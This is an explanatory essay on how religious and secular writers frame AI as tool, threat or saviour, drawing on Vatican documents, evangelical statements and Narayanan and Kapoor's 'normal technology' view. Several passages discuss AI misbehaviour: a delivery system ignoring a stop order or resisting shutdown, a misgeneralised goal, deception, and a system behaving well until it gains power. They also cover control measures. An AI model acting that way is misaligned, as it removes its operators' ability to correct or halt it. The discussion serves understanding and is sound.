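# AI as Tool, Threat or Saviour: Religious and Philosophical Framings

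## What a framing is, and the basic ideas behind this debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for machine-based systems that perform tasks which typically require human intelligence, such as writing text. Religious and philosophical writers have described it as an instrument under human direction, as a power that could destroy or displace humanity, and as an agent that could perfect or save it. Each description is a framing, which selects some features of AI and so suggests what the problem is, who is responsible and what to do. These framings are older than the systems they describe. Before there were computers, people already feared that robots would take over the world, as Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace the worry about losing control of machines to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert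 Wiener in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Entman's account of framing

Robert Entman, an American communication scholar, published the definition in the *Journal of Communication* in 1993. To frame something, as Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* explains, is to pick out certain parts of a situation and make them more salient. Salient means easier for an audience to notice, find meaningful and remember. The selection steers the audience on what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge the parties morally and what remedy to adopt. *Framing* (Entman, 2015), a Danish translation of the article, illustrates these four points with American news coverage of the Cold War. Journalists presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheist aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A text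 need not cover all four points, and one sentence can cover several.

Entman's main evidence that framing changes decisions is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Programme A would save 200 people for certain, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 on average, and 72 percent chose A. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same choice in terms of deaths. Under programme C 400 people would die, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although its outcome is the same as A's.

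What a speaker omits can matter as much as what they include. Entman cites survey research in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question was about civil rights, and a majority supported compulsory testing when it was about public health. He also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove it influenced anyone. A reader with strong convictions about civil rights may reject compulsory testing however the question is worded.

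The disease experiment is an imperfect model for arguments about AI, though, because its two wordings describe the same facts and neither can be more accurate than the other. People who call AI a tool and people who call it an agent disagree partly about the facts. One side may be closer to the truth, so a description of AI is not necessarily wrong because it is a framing.

### One ignored stop instruction, three descriptions

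Suppose that an AI system runs a company's deliveries. An operator instructs it to stop, and it carries on.

An engineer might call this a product defect. On this view, a safety function failed because of its design or training, and the manufacturer is to blame. The usual remedies are to withdraw the product, repair it, test it better and compensate anyone it harmed. An essay from The Gospel Coalition, a Protestant organisation, makes the point about blame for chatbots that misbehave: "you don't punish it; you retrain it". Such a defect can arise in training even if the code has no errors. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing system whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. The delivery system might likewise have learned "finish the round" where its makers meant "finish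 the round unless someone says stop".

A second description presents the system as a disobedient agent. An agent is a system that selects actions to bring about some outcome, whether or not it has experiences. The problem is now that being stopped gets in the way of the system's goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses nearly the same case, in which a system running a supply chain might resist shutdown at a critical moment because downtime would keep it from its objective, without wanting anything in the human sense. Repair may not be enough if the next version has the same incentive. The natural remedies are to monitor the system, restrict its access to things like power grids and banks, or not build it at all. The word "disobedient" also implies a moral judgement that the behaviour alone does not support. Bengio and colleagues define deception and the evasion of oversight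 purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness.

Someone else might call the same event a step in evolution. On this view, the problem is the operator, who is clinging to control over a successor. The cause is a historical process that nobody directs, resistance looks futile or even selfish, and the remedy is to give way or merge with the machines. An accident report is unlikely to use this framing, but some people do believe it, and it reverses the moral judgement.

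Experiments can help separate the first two descriptions. Grey and Segerie treat agency as behaviour that consistently steers outcomes toward a target despite obstacles, so an engineer can block one way of ignoring the instruction and see whether the system finds another. Even if the result were clear, both descriptions could apply, because a system that works around its operator is also a defective product, and its manufacturer is still answerable. No comparable test exists for the evolutionary description, because it centres on a judgement about whose future counts.

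### Four framings

The tool framing is the view that AI is an instrument whose effects depend on the people who make and use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a secular version in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, and hold that people can and should stay in control of it. Catholic and Protestant writers make a religious case for human direction of AI, for instance in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

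The threat framing is the view that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. Its supporters include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. According to The Gospel Coalition, he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent.

In the salvation framing, advanced AI could free humanity from scarcity, disease, death or its present limits. According to Müller, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would be able to upload their minds to computers by 2030, and that by 2045 machines would be improving themselves beyond human control or prediction.

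The relational framing is the view that AI is best understood by its place among relationships and duties, as neither servant nor master. Indigenous and East Asian writers, among others, have developed it. They focus less on what the machine is in itself than on what people owe one another, and possibly the machine, once it has a place among them.

### The basic terms

Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss another definition, an economic one, in which AGI is a single system able to do every economically valuable task. They object that the list of valuable tasks changes, because when automation makes a task cheap, people turn to other work.

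A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for how one might arise. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and later writers call it the singularity. Müller objects that the argument treats intelligence as a single scale on which any two minds can be ranked, and that its best-known proponents say little about what intelligence is. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. Müller still thinks the subject is worth discussing, because a sceptic may be wrong and the stakes are very high.

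An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would therefore count, even if everyone survived. Grey and Segerie distinguish existential risks from catastrophic ones, which harm roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery. Because nobody can learn from the mistake after an existential catastrophe, some researchers want to prioritize prevention even when the probability is low.

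Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or humanity intend. Designers and humanity can intend different things, and Bengio and colleagues note that "aligned" may refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A request can also fail to capture what a person really wants, an older problem that Müller illustrates with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that. Control, a separate matter, is the ability to adjust or halt a system when it acts in unwanted ways. The operator in the delivery example has lost control, whatever the reason.

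Eschatology is teaching about the last things: the end of history, judgement and the final state of humanity. People can hold an eschatology without expecting to live to see any of it. Apocalypticism is the expectation that the present order will soon end in a decisive event and that a new one will replace it. In everyday English, "apocalypse" means only the disaster, but in the religious sense a new world follows, so the term can fit hopeful forecasts about AI as well as grim ones. Müller finds "clear religious undertones" in talk of omniscient machines, a transformed "latter day" and immortality outside the present body.

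Idolatry is giving a made thing the trust or worship owed to God. The thing itself can be powerless, as a carved figure is, because the wrong is in how people treat it. A believer can therefore consistently hold that AI is a mere tool and that people are making an idol of it.

The image of God is the biblical teaching (Genesis 1:27) that humans have a unique likeness to God, and religious writers use it to separate persons from machines. A writer for The Gospel Coalition warns against tying human uniqueness to some ability that machines lack, an approach the writer calls the "humanity of the gaps", because people have already had to give up claims that AI would never paint or win at the board game Go.

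### What AI is and what it will bring

The four framings look like rival answers to one question, but they mix two. One is what AI is, an instrument or an agent. The other is what AI will bring, whether harm, benefit or ordinary change. "AI is a tool" answers the first and "AI will destroy us" answers the second, so two people who trade these sentences may not have contradicted each other at all. The relational framing fits neither answer to the first question, since its holders reject the choice between servant and master. Both "instrument" and "agent" are compatible with every kind of outcome:

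| | Harm | Benefit | Ordinary change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI as instrument** | One person uses AI to design a pathogen and kills millions | Scientists use AI to cure diseases | AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did |
| **AI as agent** | A superintelligence with goals hostile to human survival pursues them | An aligned superintelligence ends scarcity and death | Agents book travel and answer customers under supervision |

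People most often overlook the possibility that AI could be both a tool and a catastrophic threat. Grey and Segerie argue for it by comparing weapons. A person with a rock might harm five people and one with a bomb a hundred, while one with a nuclear weapon in 1945 could harm 250,000. They conclude that if AI is a more powerful tool than all earlier ones, a single user might harm everyone alive. The numbers are illustrations, and the conclusion depends entirely on AI being that powerful. Their reasoning still holds, since saying that a tool's effects depend on its user is no comfort when some users are malicious. A tool can also do damage without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens, even though no system is working against it.

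The threat and salvation framings share several assumptions. Müller finds that Kurzweil, who emphasises the benefits of superintelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who emphasises its risks, both expect technology to develop rapidly and bring broadly welcome changes. Both also sympathise with the transhumanist hope of overcoming human biological limits through technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critical of both framings, similarly observe that utopians and dystopians tend to treat AI as something akin to a separate species. Arguments against the prospect of a powerful AI agent therefore weaken both framings. If such an agent does arrive, the dispute between them depends largely on what its goals would be. Philosophers in Kant's tradition have held that greater rationality brings better moral understanding, which would favour the optimists. Bostrom holds that intelligence and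 morality are independent, so a highly intelligent system could have any goal.

The answers can logically be combined in any way, but the combinations need not be equally likely or equally popular. Severin Field's survey of AI experts found one cluster of opinion around AI as a controllable tool and another around AI as an uncontrollable agent. The answer to the first question may also change over time. Grey and Segerie expect commercial pressure to turn tools into agents, because customers would rather ask for an outcome ("increase customer satisfaction") than spell out every step ("send this email").

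### AI in late 2026

Developers now sell systems of the second kind. These AI agents create files, act on websites and hand work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, and judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can manage, uses a looser standard, success in half of all attempts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more of human work, and warned that METR's tests are unreliable beyond that length. METR (August 2026) reported that agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July. Some of the strongest warnings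 come from the people who build the systems. Grey and Segerie quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on what would happen if a powerful agentic model set out to destroy humanity: "I think we have basically no ability to stop it." In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for the industry to coordinate the speed of its progress.

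## The Catholic and Protestant case that AI is a human tool

Church statements that call AI a tool begin with a doctrine about human beings before they discuss the machine. A detailed Catholic example is *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published in January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis. They wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and they ask these readers to recognize that generative AI is "a tool, not a person".

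### From the image of God to the machine

The Vatican does not set its argument out as a list, but it comes to roughly this:

1. God created human beings in his image, and intelligence is an essential part of that likeness.
2. Intelligence in the full sense belongs to a whole person, who has a body, lives among other people and can know and choose the good.
3. AI imitates some of the things this intelligence produces, but it has no body, no real relationships and no conscience.
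4. AI is therefore a product of human intelligence and not another form of it.
5. Only persons can be morally responsible, so responsibility for what AI does stays with the people who make and use it.

The belief that humans bear God's image also explains why the Catholic Church is not hostile to AI as such. In Genesis, God puts the first humans in a garden to "till" and "keep" it. The Vatican takes this to mean that people should use their reason and technical skill to care for the world and develop it, so inventing things is part of their calling. In this view, a system that helps doctors diagnose disease can be a good use of these God-given abilities.

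Much then depends on what "intelligence" means. The Vatican follows Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who distinguished two ways the same human intelligence works. Reason (*ratio*) moves step by step towards a judgement, while intellect (*intellectus*) grasps a truth inwardly. Someone checking a proof uses reason to get from line to line, and intellect to see why the result has to be true. Both belong to the whole person, because in Catholic teaching body and soul form a single nature. People can therefore gain wisdom from things that are not tasks, such as an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. An artisan who sees a shape in raw material is also using intelligence, as is a friend who knows the right thing to say.

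AI research began with a narrower idea of intelligence. John McCarthy, who organised the field's founding workshop in 1956, wanted to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Under Alan Turing's test, a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican objects that such standards measure only whether a response is appropriate, regardless of how the machine arrived at it. It concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, although in a footnote it allows people to speak of "calculative thinking" in machines.

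Many philosophers of mind would object here. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, so anything with the right organisation could have one, whether it consists of neurons or silicon. The Vatican's answer, in another footnote, is that even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". On this view, nothing a machine does could count as evidence against the Vatican's position. For the same reason, the position cannot help anyone predict what machines will do, which matters a great deal for the question of control.

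In places the Vatican does rely on abilities to distinguish humans from AI. It writes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently" leaves open that a future system could. The Gospel Coalition's warning against a "humanity of the gaps" applies to this passage. Soon afterwards the Vatican makes a better argument, that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements. On this view, an unborn child or an unconscious patient has full dignity although neither can do what a chatbot does, and more capable machines would not change that.

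The better argument, however, depends entirely on the belief that God gave his image to humans and not to their artefacts. If a lack of abilities does not lower a human's dignity, then a machine's lack of abilities cannot show that the machine has no dignity. Someone who does not share the belief would therefore need a different argument.

### Responsibility stays with people

A non-believer can still accept much of what the Vatican concludes about responsibility. The Vatican describes a moral agent as someone who makes decisions freely and accepts the consequences, and holds that between a human and a machine, only the human fits this description. AI researchers use "agent" much less strictly, so they could call the delivery system that ignores an instruction to stop an agent when the Vatican would not. People who agree about everything the system does can therefore still appear to disagree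 about whether it is an agent.

Pope Francis said that a machine chooses among possibilities by fixed criteria or statistical inference, whereas humans can also decide in their hearts. The Vatican wants a human to bear ultimate responsibility for every decision that involves AI, and someone to be accountable at each stage. It says doctors should never delegate treatment decisions to AI. It admits that deep neural networks make accountability harder, because people struggle to understand how they reach their answers, but does not accept this as an excuse. It holds users who follow a system's results responsible for the power they have handed over to it. The Vatican quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

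The Vatican regards AI as a human tool but not a neutral one, because technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators. It therefore spreads the blame for harm beyond whoever used the tool badly. If a hospital buys a system that ranks patients by the cost of treating them, the system builds in a judgement about whose health matters, even when a conscientious doctor uses it. The Vatican also objects to a few powerful companies controlling the main AI applications, because those companies could use them to manipulate consciences and the democratic process.

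The Church had already tried to get commitments from such companies. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it. It has six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions signed at Hiroshima in 2024. The Call is voluntary, so it depends on the signatories' goodwill. They can also follow its principles only if someone has the technical ability to make AI systems transparent and reliable.

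### AGI as an idol and weapons as an existential risk

*Antiqua et Nova* treats AGI as hypothetical and doesn't estimate when it might arrive. The Vatican is more concerned with the hopes people attach to it. As society loses its connection with God, some are tempted to look to AI for meaning or fulfilment, which in the Catholic view they can find only in communion with God. The Vatican calls it idolatry to put AI in God's place. It argues that AI may be more seductive than the idols mocked in Psalm 115, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or at least gives the illusion of speaking.

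The Vatican then argues that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity. Humans designed the system, trained it on human writing and keep it running, so anyone who consults it as a higher being is listening to a "pale reflection" of people like themselves. In this way, humanity "becomes enslaved to its own work". This enslavement resembles the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, in that neither requires a machine that wants to rule, but only the Vatican's explanation is spiritual.

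The Vatican uses the phrase "existential risk" in its discussion of war, straight after a passage on weapons that find and strike targets without direct human involvement. It writes that it is "a small step" from machines that can kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports some AI researchers' concern that such technology could threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and says that the danger demands serious attention.

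This idea is looser than the one AI safety researchers usually have in mind, because it includes the destruction of a region, from which humanity could recover. It is also narrower, because the danger comes from weapons, whereas many researchers worry about general-purpose systems that nobody intended as weapons. The Vatican adds that people with malicious intentions are the "more immediate and pressing concern", and cites the atrocities of history as grounds for alarm. Those atrocities are good grounds for expecting people to misuse AI, but little evidence of how a new kind of system would behave if nobody were misusing it.

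Pope Francis called for a ban on the use of autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

### Leo XIV and *Magnifica Humanitas*

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical to AI. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church. According to a commentary, *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the encyclical widened the scope of *Antiqua et Nova* and gave the subject the full authority of Catholic social teaching. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII had responded to the poverty of factory workers. The date links AI to a tradition of argument about labour, wealth and power.

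Most popes let cardinals present their encyclicals. Leo presented his own on 25 May, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*, and the AI experts who attended included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. In his address, published in the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo thanked Olah for coming and, in the name of the Church, accepted his invitation "to walk together". He also said that the Church has no technical answers and does not want to displace those who have the expertise. A sceptic could point out that the occasion was good publicity for a company that sells AI. Leo called it a sign of hope that people with such differences can listen to one another.

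Early in the encyclical (paragraphs 7–10), Leo contrasts two biblical building projects. In Genesis, the people of Babel build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, the inhabitants of a ruined Jerusalem rebuild its walls together. The comparison suits the tool framing because both groups can build but differ in their purpose and how they treat one another. At the presentation, Leo connected Nehemiah with his years as a missionary in Peru, where floods destroyed homes and roads in 2017. He said he had learned there that rebuilding also means repairing bonds and restoring trust, and that nobody rebuilds alone. He also told his audience not to fear AI.

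His best-known demand, however, is severe. He says AI must be "disarmed" (110), a strong word that he told the audience he had chosen deliberately. He explained that disarming AI means freeing it from the ways of thinking that turn it into "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament and with nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone.

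The comparison shows how serious Leo thinks the matter is, but it gives governments less practical guidance than nuclear disarmament does. States can count warheads and inspect the sites where they keep them. Counting AI models would not prevent their misuse, because a model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone else design a poison. Leo's nuclear example still implies more than good intentions, because he said that every great technical power needs "public control" as well as moral discernment.

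Leo keeps the main claims of *Antiqua et Nova*. He holds that AI has no experience or conscience (99), and he calls it a valuable tool (100). He also discusses transhumanism (115–117 and 126–129). In 2025 the Vatican had objected that transhumanism treats the body as an obstacle. If body and soul are one, a person who escaped the body would lose part of what they are, so the hope of leaving biology behind rests on a mistake about human beings. The Vatican made the same objection to posthumanists, who expect technology to change people so much that they may no longer be human. Both movements would reject the charge that they despise the body, since someone can want a healthier or longer-lived body because they value it. The objection is stronger against mind uploading, which discards the body entirely.

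### Where the word "tool" fits badly

Several passages of the encyclical seem to conflict with the description of AI as a tool. Leo writes that technology "is not simply a tool" (92) and that AI is not morally neutral (104). Neither statement necessarily contradicts the tool framing, which holds that AI's effects depend on the people who make it as well as those who use it, and so allows for a product that carries its makers' values. The statements do rule out the cruder view that a technology has no moral character until someone uses it.

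Paragraph 98 causes more difficulty because Leo describes AI systems there as more "cultivated" than "built". An engineer who builds a bridge specifies its parts and can say what each is for, whereas someone who cultivates a plant chooses the soil and the seed, waters it, and waits to see what comes up. Developers of large AI models similarly choose the data and the training method but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line. Olah is known for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks because their own makers do not know.

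If Leo is right about this, calling AI a "product" shows that people made it but is not enough to show that they direct it. A hammer does nothing its maker would find mysterious. However, the makers of AI are still responsible for it even if it is more like a plant than a hammer. A gardener who introduces an invasive species is answerable for the damage, even though they did not design the plant and can no longer get rid of it.

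Leo also argues that aligning AI with morality is not enough if a few people decide what that morality is (107). If engineers built a system that did exactly what one company's board wanted, nobody would have lost control in the technical sense, but most of humanity would have no say in what the system does. This threat fits the view of AI as a tool, because the more reliably a tool does what its holder wants, the more power the holder has. Solving the technical problem of alignment could therefore worsen the political problem of who controls AI.

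At the presentation, Leo came closest to discussing uncontrollable machines when he spoke of weapons. He said he had heard of increasingly autonomous systems "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". The other dangers he listed were algorithms that deny people healthcare, work or security based on biased data, and decisions made without the people they affect. He did not discuss human extinction in the address, or the possibility that a general-purpose system might resist its operators.

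### Protestant statements

No single body can speak for Protestants as the pope can for Catholics, but American evangelicals reached similar conclusions earlier. In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Each of its twelve articles affirms some propositions and denies others. The signatories affirm that God made every human in his image, and deny that anyone should assign technology human worth or moral agency. They also deny that using AI is morally neutral, and that people can hand over their responsibility to any AI, present or future. They believe God will judge humans for their own actions and for those of the tools they create.

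The 2019 statement relies less than *Antiqua et Nova* on a philosophical account of intelligence. Its signatories do not need to show that machines cannot think, because they believe human status comes from God's decision, not from any ability. They accept that AI will far surpass many human abilities. Their position therefore avoids the "humanity of the gaps" problem almost entirely.

They also affirm, with a confidence the Vatican does not state in quite this form, that nothing humans create can thwart God's plan of redemption or replace humanity as the bearers of his image. This is a statement of faith about how history ends, like the same belief applied to war or plague, and it leaves open the possibility that AI will do great harm in the meantime. Christians who trusted in providence have died in epidemics, and most churches do not treat that trust as a reason to skip precautions.

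In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting passed a resolution on AI and other emerging technologies. They called on Christians to approach these technologies with eschatological hope, meaning confidence in God's final victory, rather than with uncritical acceptance or fearful rejection. They repeated that human value does not depend on what people do or contribute, and asked leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate the technologies with great care. Such resolutions express the views of the delegates at one meeting and do not bind local churches.

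In May 2025, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to President Trump. They supported the rapid development of powerful AI tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed building autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody knows how to control. In the letter, "tool" refers only to the kind of AI that Moore and Rodriguez think people should build, which implies that another kind is possible.

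### Can people control something that has no inner life?

Even if the theologians are right that AI has no experience, conscience or soul, it does not follow that people can control it. Viruses and wildfires have no inner life, yet they are often hard to control, and a chess program can beat the people who wrote it without wanting anything. An AI system could likewise evade its operator's instructions, whether or not that counts as disobedience. Control depends on whether people can predict what a system will do, notice when it goes wrong and stop it in time, and the argument from the image of God has no bearing on any of these.

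Paragraph 45 of *Antiqua et Nova* partly concedes the point. It maintains that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", but adds that people may become less able to control them as they get better at learning independently. The concession is more convincing than the claim, because in the coin game that Bengio and colleagues describe, the system pursued a different goal from the one humans had assigned it. Unlike the Vatican's earlier wording, Leo's image of cultivation allows for this kind of surprise.

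The theologians' best available answer is that "AI is a tool" is mainly a claim about who must answer for AI, and partly an instruction about how to treat it, and was never meant as a guarantee of safety. The Vatican's wording supports this reading. Towards the end of its document, it writes that people *should* use AI "only as a tool to complement human intelligence". That instruction makes sense only if people could do otherwise, for instance by giving a system authority that they cannot easily take back.

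A law in Exodus (21:28–29) shows how someone can be responsible for harm without full control over its cause. If an ox gores someone to death, its owner is not liable unless the ox was in the habit of goring and the owner had been warned but failed to pen it in. The ox is not a moral agent, and the owner was not directing it when it charged, but he is guilty of the death because he ignored the warning. Developers who release a system after their own tests show that it evades instructions are in much the same position, and saying they could not have stopped it makes the case against them worse.

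This answers the common objection that nobody can be responsible for what a self-learning machine does because nobody could foresee it. Developers may be unable to foresee a particular act and still know that the system is prone to acts of that kind. The consequence is also stricter than the word "tool" suggests, since someone who cannot build a strong enough fence should not keep the ox. The Vatican reasons this way about autonomous weapons and medical decisions. Moore and Rodriguez extend the reasoning to AGI, which *Antiqua et Nova* does not do.

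Even so, the Exodus law depends on a community that survives the accident, can hold the owner to account and can build better fences afterwards. No such community would remain after an existential catastrophe. Believers still expect God to judge those responsible, as the 2019 statement affirms, but that judgement would come too late to protect anyone. A duty that applies only after harm is therefore not enough for risks of this size. Before anyone builds or releases a system, the theologians would have to require evidence from tests of its behaviour that it can be controlled.

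## The philosophical case that AI is an ordinary technology

Secular writers who call AI a tool start from what technology is, or from how earlier technologies spread, so they do not need the belief that humans bear God's image. Some also argue that people can keep AI under control, a claim that the theologians' doctrine could not support.

### Aristotle and the instrumental definition

In the *Politics*, Aristotle classed instruments by the work they do for someone. He called the rudder a lifeless instrument of the ship's pilot, the look-out man a living one, and a slave a "living possession". He then imagined tools that could do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus. If shuttles could weave and plectrums play the lyre by themselves, he wrote, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

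By this standard, an AI agent that books flights unsupervised is still an instrument, because it is doing someone else's work. But Aristotle's instruments include people, who can think and disobey. Calling something an instrument therefore describes its role without guaranteeing that it will stay in that role. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that Daedalus's statues run away unless someone ties them down. Aristotle also believed that some humans were slaves by nature, which shows how easily people mistake a role that benefits them for a fact about whoever fills it.

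In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger questioned the modern definition of technology as a means to human ends and a human activity. He accepted that this is correct, for a jet aircraft as much as for a hand tool, but thought it left out what matters most about modern technology. The definition also leaves out what a government would want to know about AI, such as how quickly it will change the economy and whether its operators can stop it, and answering those questions requires evidence.

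### Why new methods may change society slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor try to supply that evidence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They do not claim that progress will stop at the stage they describe, and they say they do not know what comes after it.

*AI as Normal Technology* makes its case for slow change by separating several processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the social process by which more people and firms start using the products, and it may require new habits, laws and ways of organising work. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only invention. In Narayanan's World Bank slides, which share the paper's title, the language model is the invention,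 an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters.

Those who see AI as an ordinary technology use electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

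Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it had relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Learning is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they could not safely practise at that rate on real roads.

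These examples are more convincing for hospitals and cars than for office software, which a company can deliver to millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a product is different from using it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Those figures are now two years old. A more serious objection is that AI might do some of the work of adapting a firm to AI, whereas electricity could not help anyone redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this adaptation to be hard, because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten and each organisation has to learn by trial and error.

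### Control without solving superintelligence

Even slow change could end badly if nobody could control the result. Narayanan and Kapoor split this worry into two steps. First, AI systems become more capable and so gain power, meaning the ability to change their environment. Second, that power leads to a loss of control. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they try to make sure a powerful system has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to keep growing, but they want to stop capability from turning into power.

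The owner of the delivery system that ignored an instruction to stop could let it plan routes but give it no access to the bank account, and could fit the vans with a separate cut-off switch. These measures would limit the damage even if the system were a brilliant planner with badly chosen goals. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow such measures from ordinary engineering. In computer security, the principle of "least privilege" gives a system only the access its task requires. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading. Designers can also make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose business to a less careful rival.

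The plan depends on people using AI staying roughly as capable as AI alone. That is no longer true in chess, where a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they could be proved wrong if either prediction fails.

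The prediction about persuasion is harder to test than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. By that standard, an AI that raised far more money than professional fundraisers would not refute them, although it would surely make their position harder to defend. Experimenters cannot ethically try to persuade volunteers to ruin themselves, so the most important cases may stay untested until someone attempts this outside an experiment.

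The plan also requires companies to withhold access that might be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. AI will probably cause some harms that are easy to trace and others that are not. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, including the weapons that most worry the popes.

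Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. The standard illustration is an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to make more. They answer that no firm would give that much power to a system that had not done well in lesser jobs. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off. This is a good answer to the story about literal-minded machines, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well only until it has power, since such a system would also do well in the lesser jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals.

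### Why they prefer resilience to restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the policy of letting very few people build AI, which would make sense if AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence. The policy includes licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They think it would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures. They also think it would leave everyone relying on a few models with the same flaws, like the shared flaws that let worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

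Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. A model cannot determine from a request for a persuasive email whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. Similarly, suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous biological materials to a terrorist, whether or not the terrorist had a chatbot's help.

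Many resilience measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, are useful whichever side is right about superintelligence. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and open models as a defence against concentrated power, and they concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They see no compromise, because restricting access would make the ordinary risks worse. A government therefore has to decide which danger it takes more seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor reject using probability estimates for this decision because they think such estimates have no sound basis.

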